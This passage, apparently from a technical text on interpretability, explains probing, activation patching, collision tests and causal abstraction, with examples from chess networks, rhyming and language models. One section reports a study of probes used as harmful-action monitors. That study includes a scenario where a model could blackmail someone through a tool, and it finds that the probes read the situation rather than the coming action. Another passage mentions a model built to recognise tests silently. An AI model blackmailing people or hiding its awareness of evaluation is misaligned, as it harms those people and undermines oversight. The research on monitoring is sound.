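A probe can predict a variable with high accuracy even when the variable is missing from the network's representations by the definition used here. *FactoryBench* (2026) tested whether a probe could detect a fault in an industrial machine from Qwen3-4B's activations. It could, but a classifier given simple statistics of the raw sensor signal scored 0.83. Another classifier, given the activations of an untrained network, scored 0.84, which was as good as the trained model, so the network had added nothing that the probe could use.

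The untrained network is a separate baseline because even random layers do some computation. In the example above, with entries *a* and *b*, one unit could compute max(0, *a* + *b*) and another max(0, −*a* − *b*). Their sum is 2 when the entries are equal and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe on these units can tell the two cases apart. A wide enough random layer will contain units close to these by chance, so a probe on its activations would beat a linear probe on the input even though the network was never trained.

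Several recent studies have found that probes can succeed even on untrained networks. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared a molecule-building network with an untrained one and attributed what its probes could decode to the architecture instead of training. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), classifiers could read certain remainders of a number from its digits or from a random network. (In base 8, for example, the last digit is the remainder after division by 8.) But early in training, the leading digit of the answer was already easier to read from the network being trained than from the random one, and it became more readable as training continued.

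In *Learning to Read Out*, probes on the untrained model scored 0.86 to 0.89 on three sets of questions that required comparing numbers. The probes' training and test questions used different pairs but shared individual numbers, so a probe could learn a value for each number from its token and make the comparison itself.

### Random features and the reverse test

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* measures how well linear probes work on a network with random weights. Its simulation starts with two hidden numbers, turns them into 256 random waves and feeds only the waves to a small network. Linear probes recovered both numbers from the random network with an *R*² close to 1 once it had about 100 units. At that width, high probe accuracy did not distinguish the random network from one trained to report the numbers.

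The *reverse test* uses a linear map to predict the activation from the variables, and measures the share of the activation's variance explained. In the earlier two-number example, suppose the unrelated quantity *n* has three times the standard deviation of the signal *s*. A probe still reads *s* perfectly, but *s* explains only 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of the variance. In the simulation, the reverse *R*² levelled off at about 0.2 for random networks. At 1,024 units it was 0.78 for a network trained normally and 0.99 for one also trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

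The researchers then tested the image model DINOv3 on drawn scenes, probing for the positions of four people and two animals.

| | Trained DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward *R*², fixed probe settings | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse *R*² | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The reverse scores have a ceiling, because twelve position variables can explain at most the variance along the activation's twelve most variable directions. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained model reached 35% of that ceiling and the random model reached 5%.

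A probe can miss half of the readable signal because of a single setting. The probe that scored 0.33 on the random network was trained with a fixed penalty on large weights, which handicapped it because that network's activations vary less. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the probe scored 0.66 on the same network.

The reverse test can't show that a variable is missing. A low score means the variable accounts for little of the activation's variance, but a network may still use a variable stored along a low-variance direction, on a curve or in superposition. Researchers can use the test to avoid reading too much into a successful probe.

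### Positive controls

None of these baselines measures how often the probe would find a variable that is there. This rate is the probe's *detection power*, and you can estimate it with a *positive control*, which is a test on a network known to contain the variable. The artificial activations in the study of the ternary language model Cloe were a positive control. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a more realistic one. It applies ten linear probes built on an ordinary model to a model organism, which is a model made to have a particular property, in this case recognising a test without mentioning it. The probes come from another model, so they could fail because the coordinates changed. Adding probes refitted on the model organism would therefore be useful.

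A positive control can itself fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) evaluates a test of whether removing a direction from a model's activations harms its prediction of a particular word more than its other predictions. As a positive control, the researchers removed directions that the model's gradients linked to the word. The test detected 79% of them at one layer of Pythia-160M and 100% at another. It detected only 7% at one layer of the larger Pythia-410M, but the removal harmed the other predictions more in 93% of cases there. The control mostly failed to produce the effect the test was meant to detect, so the 7% is weak evidence about the test's power.

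Simulated controls may also be too easy. Braun designed a probing method to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions in training. In simulations, it detected a difference of one or two percentage points in accuracy 80% of the time. On real models, a correction for differences in the questions' wording varied more than the chance fluctuations it was compared with. Allowing for this raised the *p*-value of his only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. His method also found nothing in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Nobody knows whether those models' activations mark a question as familiar, so the method may have missed a signal or there may have been none to find.

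Sample size also limits power. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) estimates power by simulation and uses the conventional target of 0.8. Suppose a probe's true accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no question is 55%. With 100 test examples, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level detects the difference from guessing only about a quarter of the time. Reaching a power of 0.8 takes about 620 examples. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), which included physiological measurements, reports a null result for which all the positive controls had passed. A subsequent calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual.

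A good control for probes would be to plant the variable in real activations at several strengths, encoded in several ways, including as products and circles, and record how often each decoder finds it.

### How much a null result should change

Let π be the probability that the variable is present before the test, *w* the power and α the false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is present after a null result is

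π(1 − *w*) / [π(1 − *w*) + (1 − π)(1 − α)].

With π = 0.5, α = 0.05 and a power of 0.9, this is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.475), or about 10%. With a power of 0.3, it is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.475), or 42%.

| Power | Present after a null result, if 50% likely before | Present after a null result, if 90% likely before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 90% |

In the last row, the probe "finds" the variable equally often whether or not it is present, so a null result is no evidence either way. The last column may suit a variable that a network could hardly do its task without, such as the ball's position in Breakout.

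Researchers disagree about how to treat failed probes. Braun, summarising an earlier review, calls a negative result weak evidence of absence. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) is stricter, allowing a negative result to support only the conclusion "not established" in experiments on whether models use a cue in explaining themselves. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Yetman agrees that one failed probe is poor evidence, but argues that the failure of every attempted probe is "strong (though defeasible) evidence" that the information is absent.

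The calculation explains most of this disagreement. A null result from one linear probe of unknown power deserves little weight, so "not established" is a sensible way to report it. If a positive control has shown that the probe has a power of 0.9 against the plausible codes, reporting "not established" is too cautious, because the null result should lower the probability from 50% to 10%.

Yetman's claim depends on how different the probes are. Suppose two probes each have a power of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. If their errors are independent, the chance that the variable is present after both fail is about 9%. If they always make the same errors, it is 24%, the same as with one probe. Ten linear probes at the same layer are closer to the second situation. They may also all be applied at the wrong position. In the study of objects in containers, probes at the end of the text failed,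 although the contents were readable at the objects' names.

Failed probes are also not strong evidence that information is absent in Yetman's sense, because he defines it as mutual information, which a layer that preserves its input always retains. They can be strong evidence only against usable information, which is closer to his separate requirement that the network be able to exploit the information. Even if every probe fails, the network may compute its answer from other variables, so the failure does not make it likely that the network relies on something like a look-up table, contrary to what Yetman suggests.

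### Signs that a probe is guessing

Even an accurate probe makes errors, which may or may not come from the network. For example, if a probe classifies an account as locked when it isn't, the network may have miscounted the login attempts. Researchers can check this using *split-half agreement*. They train two new probes on separate halves of the data and compare their outputs on the cases the original probe got wrong. If the network encodes a definite but wrong value, both probes should tend to output it. If there is no value to read, each probe fits the noise in its own half of the data, and the two often disagree.

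In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was given about 4,000 invented records of login sessions in which a third failed attempt locks the account. A linear probe identified the session's state 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier given only the text. The probe could not reliably distinguish two failed attempts from three, scoring 50.8% in the hardest cases. Its confidence was 79 to 93% when it was wrong, but in those cases two probes, each trained on half the data, agreed only 34% of the time.

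The disagreement between the probes is good evidence that their errors didn't reveal a stored miscount. The model may still have stored a correct count, because linear probes would also disagree if the count were in a form they couldn't decode. For example, two linear probes for the colour of a piece in Othello-GPT would disagree because they would fit noise, even though a nonlinear probe can decode the colour. The errors were also partly systematic. The probe correctly identified two failures 82% of the time immediately after the second attempt, but only 10% of the time after five to eight uneventful turns. It had probably learned to use something that changes with the length of the record. Probes that share such a bias could agree on a wrong count even if the model didn't store one.

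Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, sort individual errors in another way, by comparing a linear probe's predictions with the model's own judgement. They gave Qwen3.5 models planning questions with a proposed answer, such as whether a certain fact could ever become true, and trained the probe to predict whether the answer was valid.

| Probe | Model's judgement | Label | Share of all samples |
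|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Latent absent | 18.0% |
| Right | Wrong | Externalization failure | 32.0% |

The second label suggests that the model had computed the answer but did not output it. Such cases made up 45% of samples on questions about the immediate effects of an action, where the probe was 88% accurate. This is reasonable evidence that the model contained information its output did not reflect.

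However, the probe was only 66% accurate across all the tasks, and guessing between "valid" and "invalid" would be right half the time. If the probe either reads the answer correctly or guesses evenly, its guesses should be right about as often as they are wrong. The 18% of samples where it guessed wrong then imply another 18% where it guessed right, leaving about 14% as genuine externalization failures, not 32%. Lucky guesses inflate the count most on the hardest tasks. On two of them, the probe's accuracy was near 58%, yet about 30% of samples were labeled externalization failures.

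The "latent absent" label has the opposite problem, since it covers both answers the model never computed and answers a linear probe can't read. Huang and colleagues predicted that supplying the missing facts about which states are reachable would mainly help with these errors. The facts corrected 14.3% of them and 12.2% of the externalization failures, a difference well within chance, so the sorting did not predict which errors the facts would fix. Changing the activations directly would be a better test of whether the model could use what the probe read.

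## Finding a variable without decoding it: activation patching and collision tests

A probe can find a variable only if it can decode the variable's representation. Activation patching avoids this limit by using the network's own later layers in place of a probe. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and lets the later layers compute the output. If the output changes, the copied activation must carry information about a difference between the inputs, and the later layers must respond to it.

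The researcher doesn't need to know the format, because copying a whole vector copies everything stored in it. In the earlier example, a network stores a signal *s* and an unrelated quantity *n*, rotated by an unknown angle. Suppose *n* is 1 in both runs, while *s* is 2 in the first and −2 in the second. Replacing both entries of the first run's activation with those from the second changes *s* from 2 to −2 whatever the angle, and any output that depends on *s* changes with it. The same would be true if the network stored the signal as a product or on a circle.

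But patching doesn't show what the information is. Replacing the whole first layer would change the output simply because it swaps one input for the other. An effect somewhere the two inputs were identical is more informative, because the network must have moved information there or computed it there.

### Choosing positions that call for looking ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues applied patching to the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, without the search program that normally accompanies it. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every layer has a separate activation for each square. "Move" here means one player's turn, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

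The researchers wanted positions that a player could not solve by rules of thumb. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They used a much smaller network (390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million) as a proxy for rules of thumb, and discarded any puzzle in which this network gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%.

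They also required Leela to assign a probability of at least 50% to each of those moves, and the small network to assign at least 50% to the opponent's reply, because the third move can't be predicted if the reply can't. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

The researchers then paired each puzzle with a slightly altered position in which the winning move no longer worked. They generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate if it cut Leela's probability for the original move to below 10% but lowered the small network's log odds for that move by at most 0.2. (The log odds of a probability *p* are log[*p*/(1 − *p*)].) They rejected candidates that made the player's position much better, since a new, stronger move could then explain the drop in Leela's probability. They chose the remaining candidate that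 changed the small network's move probabilities least.

### The square where the third move lands

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. An altered version of the position differs on h6. The researchers copied one square's activation at one layer from the run on the altered position into the run on the original, and measured how far the log odds of the knight move fell.

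In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, since the boards differ there. In the late layers, patching g6 had the largest effect, because the network scores a move using only its start and end squares. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from patching h4, where the rook would land two moves later, even though the input at h4 was the same in both positions.

The whole set of puzzles showed the same pattern. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's target. That effect averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because it uses the largest of 61 effects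 in each puzzle.

The second move's target square showed no such importance, but the researchers suggest that their measure may have missed it. If a patch removed the opponent's best reply from the network's calculation, the player's first move would look no worse, so its log odds need not fall. A null result from patching therefore depends on both what the activation contains and what the researcher measures at the output.

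The researchers next asked how information about the third move reaches the first. Each layer of a transformer has several *attention heads*, each with its own weights for every pair of positions. When they patched Leela's 360 heads one at a time, the twelfth head in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. It often copies information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Zeroing the single weight between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

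Other heads connect squares that are, for example, a knight's move apart. If the third move puts a knight on a square, these heads could compute what it would attack from there. The researchers blocked only the heads that matched the piece due to land on that square, so that those heads could not carry information out of it. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose best line continued past the third move. Blocking the heads for other piece types made little difference. This is hard to explain if the square matters only because of what is on it now.

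The pattern in L12H12 also suggested a design for a probe. To judge whether a square *y* is the third move's target, it computes

score(*y*) = (*U h*ᵧ) · (*V h*ₜ) + *c*,

where *h*ᵧ is the activation at *y*, *h*ₜ is the activation at the first move's target, and the probe learns *U*, *V* and *c*. Such a probe is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in each of the two activations separately. After layer 12 it picked the right square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. But every puzzle in the set has a forced line that Leela plays correctly, so the figure doesn't tell us how often Leela represents its third move in an ordinary game.

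### What this means for the failed chess decoder

The board decoder tested earlier found no plan, possibly because chess networks don't look ahead. These findings make that explanation less plausible, but they don't refute it, because the decoder read a different network and had to return complete boards. Jenner and colleagues looked only for a square, and chose positions where looking ahead was likely.

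Even in Leela, the evidence comes mostly from sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining 17% of the selected puzzles.

A useful test would be to train a board decoder on Leela in the same way and apply it to puzzles where patching the third move's square has a large effect. If it returned nonsense on those puzzles too, the other network's decoder failure would be very weak evidence about planning.

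### Longer and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of the first move. Probes did not often find the seventh move's target, but they found it more often than probes on a random network did.

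Cruz also grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, revealing differences that an average over all puzzles would hide. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the third move went elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

In a further 609 puzzles, two first moves were about equally good, and Leela gave each a probability of around one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This suggests that the network compares lines, which the earlier study had not tested. Cruz's probes could also read the opponent's replies (the second and fourth moves), but patching their squares showed no significant direct effect. The study could not determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

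### Solutions that do not reach the output

A network may compute a good move and still play another. To look for such cases, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapted the logit lens to the chess network Leela. The usual version doesn't work well here, because Leela rescales the residual stream after every update, and the later layers depend on this. Sandmann and colleagues removed the later updates and the constants added during rescaling, but kept the rescaling itself. They then passed the activations of all 64 squares to the part of the network that scores moves.

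The lens produced a playable policy at every layer. In a tournament between the layers, the policy read from the input had a rating of 351, layer 11's had 1,117 and the full network's had 2,268. In some puzzles, an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles* and collected 8,648 of them, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues.

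A puzzle counts as forgotten if any earlier layer solved it, so some may have been solved by luck. About 78% of the correct moves were captures and 77% were checks, so a weak layer biased toward captures and checks would find many of them without any calculation. However, 63% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved just before the last feed-forward block, the final step before the output. Patching and probing also gave similar results for forgotten and solved puzzles. The bilinear probe found the third move in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones.

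In 68% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves. To counter this, they calculated the direction at layer 13 that makes it favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and steered the activations the opposite way. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

That figure probably overstates how many hidden solutions the steering uncovered. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The reported totals imply that, of the 519 newly solved puzzles, roughly 280 were forgotten ones and 240 were ones no layer had solved. Another 129 puzzles went from solved to unsolved. Most forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice, so a less cautious network should solve some of them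 even if it had never worked out the answer before steering. The difference between 62.4% and 34.4% is better evidence that the network had found solutions and then overridden them, although the puzzles that no layer solved may be harder.

### Readable rhymes that most models do not use

Rhyming couplets offer a similar test for language models, as they did for the Jacobian lens. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They gave each model the first line of a couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and trained a linear probe to predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line, about eight tokens after the line break.

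In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. The models therefore had information about the rhyme before they started writing the second line.

To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui copied activations from a prompt ending in "fear" into a run on the prompt ending in "fright", and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". They did this for five pairs of prompts, with 20 continuations each. The table shows the share of continuations that rhymed with the word from the copied prompt when they patched all layers at one position.

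| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly to patching at the line break. Around layer 30, patching the last word stopped working and patching the line break began to work. Patching the line break at layer 33 alone changed the rhyme in 63% of continuations, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78%, which is wide because there were few prompt pairs. As a control, Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the last word with zeros or with one from an unrelated sentence. Neither produced the new rhyme more than occasionally, so the effect of patching isn't explained by a general disturbance to the activations.

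Even in Gemma, the patch may have carried the rhyme's sound rather than a particular word. In the other models, the line break may gather information from "fright" through attention, while later tokens attend directly to "fright". The null results fit this explanation, but they don't quite prove that the models don't use the line break, since the original word was still there and could have counteracted the patch. A stricter test would change the last word and hold the line break at its original activation. If the rhyme changed as often as it did when the line break could change too, the information at the line break would be unnecessary.

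### Collision tests

Patching can give good evidence that an activation carries a variable, but it is much less useful for showing that one is absent. A *collision test* addresses absence directly. Suppose two inputs *x* and *x*′ differ in the variable, but the network gives them the same activation. Any decoder *f* must then return

*f*(*h*(*x*)) = *f*(*h*(*x*′)),

and so gives a wrong answer for at least one of them. This applies to every possible decoder, including those nobody has tried. No series of failed probes can establish as much.

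For example, suppose a recurrent network controls the earlier robot, which has to move a key between boxes and can ignore a coin. The hidden state is all that the network keeps from one step to the next. If the state is identical whether the coin is in box 3 or box 4, the network has lost that distinction and no later step can recover it. But a single collision doesn't show whether the state distinguishes other cases, such as a coin within the robot's reach. To conclude that the coin's location is absent altogether, a researcher would have to find collisions for every location of the coin, across many arrangements of the robot and the key.

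In a collision test on a transformer, the activations also have to match at every position in a layer, or at least at every position that later tokens can still attend to. A match at the last token alone proves little, because the information may be at an earlier token, as it was in the experiment with objects in containers.

Exact collisions of this kind are very rare. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with random initial weights and unlimited numerical precision almost surely gives different activations to different inputs. Failing to find a collision is therefore almost no evidence that the network represents a variable in a usable form, since even an untrained network would pass this test.

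Computers round numbers, so small differences can disappear. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, neighbouring numbers near 100 are 0.5 apart, so adding 0.1 to 100 gives 100 again. Differences that survive rounding are a harder problem. Even a tiny one can't be safely ignored, because a later layer may magnify it or it may add up with others.

A variable can be readable from many activations together even if it barely changes each one. Suppose each of 400 entries has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and changing a yes-or-no variable shifts every entry by 0.1σ. The best decoder that reads one entry is right 52% of the time. The shifts combine to 0.1σ × √400 = 2σ, so the best decoder that reads all 400 entries is right 84% of the time. Comparing the activations entry by entry would make this look like a near-collision, even though the variable is quite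 readable. In a network without noise, even smaller shifts could be readable.

Patching is a sensible way to test a near-collision. If exchanging the two activations leaves the output unchanged across many contexts where the variable should matter, then the network doesn't use the remaining difference for that output. The variable might still be readable, so the result is stronger evidence that it is unused than that it is missing.

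### Side effects, backups and unnatural activations

Changing one fact about an input usually changes others. A pawn on h6 affects which squares are under attack, how safe the king is, and whether a later rook move gives checkmate. An effect at h4 shows that some consequence of the pawn reached h4, but doesn't by itself show that the network represents the rook's move. Using several altered inputs that share only the variable of interest helps, as does making a more specific edit, as in the Sokoban experiments that redirected a planned route.

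Patching can also miss a variable that the network stores twice. If two entries both hold 1 and the next layer takes the larger, setting one of them to 0 changes nothing, but setting both to 0 changes the result. Ma and Rui found something similar when they looked for the attention heads that carry information about the rhyme to Gemma's line break. Patching single heads had no measurable effect, and patching the three most likely heads together had almost none, but patching five changed the rhyme in 46% of continuations.

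Another danger is that the edited activation may be one the network would never produce on its own. Patching a whole activation at least inserts a vector from a real run, but many studies replace only part of a vector, along directions fitted to produce the expected effect. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can connect two unrelated facts.

They imagine a language model with an extra entry *g* that records the gender of a sentence's subject and that no later layer reads. Let *g* be −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and let another entry *n* make the verb singular at −1 and plural at +1. The model writes "is" after either subject, so *n* is −1 in both cases. A researcher now describes the activation with two new coordinates,

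*z*₁ = *g* and *z*₂ = *n* − *g*.

For "the man", *z*₁ is −1 and *z*₂ is 0. Replacing *z*₁ with its value for "the woman" changes it to 1 and leaves *z*₂ at 0. Converting back gives *g* = 1 and *n* = *z*₂ + *z*₁ = 1, so the model writes "are". The link between gender and number exists only in the researcher's coordinates, so the experiment wrongly seems to show that the subject's gender controls the number of the verb.

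This also happened with a plausible variable in a real model. When Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, it might keep track of whether to carry a one. Sutter and colleagues fitted a linear map that seemed to find this variable, because swapping it changed the tens digit as expected. After they deleted the two dimensions involved, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before and an average of 99.12% when they deleted random pairs of dimensions. The two dimensions could control the answer, but the model hardly needed them to add. The researchers acknowledge that language models can compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

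Plotting the activations also helped distinguish genuine cases from spurious ones. In a genuine case of subject-verb agreement, activations for sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those for sentences with plural subjects lay in the plural region. In the spurious cases, activations for ordinary inputs differed along one direction, but the output changed along a perpendicular one.

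### Maps flexible enough to find any algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. A researcher fits an invertible *alignment map* that turns an activation into new coordinates, assigns some of them to a variable in the algorithm, and swaps their values between two inputs. The test succeeds if the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Researchers may want to allow a nonlinear map, since the network may store the variable nonlinearly.

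In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that this test can match essentially any algorithm to any network that solves the same task if the maps are unrestricted. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer gives different inputs different activations, and that some activation at each layer can produce each output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

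If there are no collisions, meaning that no two inputs share an activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and return an activation that produces the required output. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

They tried this on Pythia language models with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, the test succeeded almost perfectly on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and their success during training roughly followed the model's success at the task.

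The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing a map on such new inputs is therefore a useful check, as is testing it on networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and the carry-one result shows that even a linear map can mislead.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although there is a clear one in small recurrent networks. Anyone who claims to have found one in a language model should therefore rule out simpler explanations, such as an unfamiliar basis or a poorly chosen variable.

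### From results to a diagnosis

The table combines patching with the previous section's refitted probes and baselines, and "works" means the same as it did there. The failed chess decoder belongs in the last row because nobody has refitted it at the intermediate layers or patched the network it was meant to read.

| Diagnosis | Pattern of results | What to check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
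| Missing | Linear and nonlinear probes that passed positive controls fail at every relevant position, or inputs that differ in the variable collide throughout a layer | Other layers and positions, and small differences spread over many entries |
| Other basis | The carried-over decoder fails, a refitted linear probe works, and patching changes the output | Whether an aligned version of the old decoder also works |
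| Nonlinear code | Linear probes fail, a nonlinear probe works on new kinds of input, and edits based on it change the output as predicted | Whether the probe or map computes the variable itself |
| Other variable | Patching changes the output and probes for the expected variable fail, but a probe for a related variable works and editing that variable has the predicted effect | Whether the expected variable is a combination of the ones found |
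| Unused | A probe works, but patching the activation does not change an output that should depend on the variable | Backup copies, other positions, and outputs the researcher did not measure |
| Undecided | Probes of unknown power fail, or patching has an effect that no decoder explains | Positive controls, refitted decoders and more specific edits |

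## Probing for meaning instead of raw state

A *semantic probe* looks for a concept, relation, goal or plan, whereas the chess decoder could return only complete boards. For example, a network may still encode a yes-or-no answer to whether it predicts winning a piece, even after it has discarded most of the board. But many concepts follow from the current situation, so a probe may be able to read them even if the network has no plan.

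### Where the labels come from

The simplest semantic probe is a refitted probe whose labels describe a concept. The difficulty is getting the labels.

If a program can compute the right answer, it can supply the labels for a probe. The chess probe that found the target square of the third move took its labels from known best lines. Such labels describe the position, not what the network has computed about it. If a network misses the winning line in a fifth of the positions, a probe that decoded its representations perfectly would be marked wrong in those positions. Jenner and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only puzzles that the chess network Leela solved.

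*Latent Causal Probing* (2024) takes labels from a causal model of the training data, which specifies how hidden variables produced the observed text. If a hidden variable helps determine the next observation, computing it can help a language model predict that observation. The paper also defines cases that the training data leave open. For example, if no training text shows a robot walking into a wall, a rule that makes the robot stop and a rule that makes it bounce back would both fit the data. A probe that disagreed with the label for the robot's position after a collision might therefore be reading the network correctly.

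Contrasting inputs are cheaper. A researcher collects activations from texts with and without a concept, and uses the difference between the averages as the probe's direction:

*w* = mean(*h* with the concept) − mean(*h* without it).

The direction *w* also reflects any other difference between the two sets. Suppose *h* = *cu* + *tv*, where *c* is +1 or −1 for the concept, *t* is +1 or −1 for the tone of the text, and *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions of length 1. If *c* and *t* always agree in the contrasting texts, *w* is 2(*u* + *v*) and the probe's score is 2(*c* + *t*). The probe identifies the concept perfectly in texts where *c* and *t* agree, but when they disagree its score is zero whatever the value of *c*.

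To probe for plans, researchers can let an episode finish and label earlier activations with what the network went on to do, as in the Sokoban experiments. These labels record only actions, so if a network drops a plan halfway, its earlier activations are labeled with what it did instead, and a probe that correctly read the abandoned plan would be marked wrong.

### When a probe reads the situation

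A monitor that warned of a harmful action before the model took it would be more useful than one that described the prompt. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) tested three semantic readouts for this ability, each on a different model.

One direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model (AUROC 1.000). Its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 143 contexts taken just before the assistant's turn, or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe response that the researchers had started for it. The direction encoded which model was running. These counts show that the alarm failed, but they don't show that the direction held no information, because scores can be in the right order and still all fall below a threshold.

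On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers placed probes at the last token of such unsafe openings. The probes classified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another gave no gain in five of six combinations.

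A probe can reach an AUROC of 0.8 by detecting only the subject area. Suppose a model continues 80% of unsafe openings about one subject and 20% of those about another, and both are equally common. A probe that detects only the subject would have an AUROC of 0.80, even though it can't tell which openings the model will continue within either subject. It would be useless on a third subject, which fits the poor transfer.

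The last test used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone through a tool. The directions had sensible meanings, but when two prompts began the same way, the model's states were indistinguishable until the first word that differed. This must be true of any transformer whose tokens attend only to earlier ones, so no monitor can predict an action that depends on information the model hasn't received. Steering along the emotion directions affected behaviour, but the effect looked less specific when Fomin and colleagues compared it with steering towards cats, weather, sports or geography. These learned directions are a stricter control than random ones because they also push activations in ways the model normally uses.

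The study is evidence against using these three readouts as early warnings, but it doesn't show that models never represent a coming action. A model may not have chosen an action by the token where the probe is applied, whereas the chess and rhyming experiments used tasks where looking ahead helps.

### Propositional probes

A list of concepts doesn't show how they relate. If probes find "Alice", "Bob", "Laos" and "Peru" in a text, we still don't know who lives where. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) set out to decode complete statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

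Each text described two people, giving each a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The probes were trained on simple template sentences. The harder test texts were short stories and their Spanish translations, both written by GPT-3.5. The model studied was Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-following version of Llama 2.

For each of the four categories, a linear probe reads the activation at every token and returns either a value, such as "Laos", or nothing. The probe's direction for each value is the average activation for that value minus the average over all values. The probes need only one direction per value, so 50 names and 50 countries require 100 directions, even though they can be combined into 2,500 statements about where people live.

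To join the values, Feng and colleagues used earlier evidence that an activation contains a *binding vector* alongside the concept itself. The two activations in a pair are roughly

*h*(Alice) = *f*(Alice) + *b*₁ and *h*(Laos) = *g*(Laos) + *b*₁′,

while Bob and Peru carry *b*₂ and *b*₂′. The researchers looked for a matrix *H* that makes *b*₁ᵀ*Hb*₁′ large and *b*₁ᵀ*Hb*₂′ small. Their algorithm then assigns each country, occupation and food to the name with the highest binding score.

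They could have fitted *H* to labelled pairs, but it would then have covered only the binding vectors in their simple training texts. They derived it from the model's own responses instead:

1. They shift the two names' binding vectors to their midpoint, and do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where, so it gives the right answer an average probability of 0.5.
2. They nudge Alice's activation by *x* and Laos's by *y*, nudge the other pair the opposite way, and measure the new average probability, *F*(*x*, *y*).
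3. They take *H* to be the mixed second derivative of *F*, which measures how far the effect of one nudge depends on the other.

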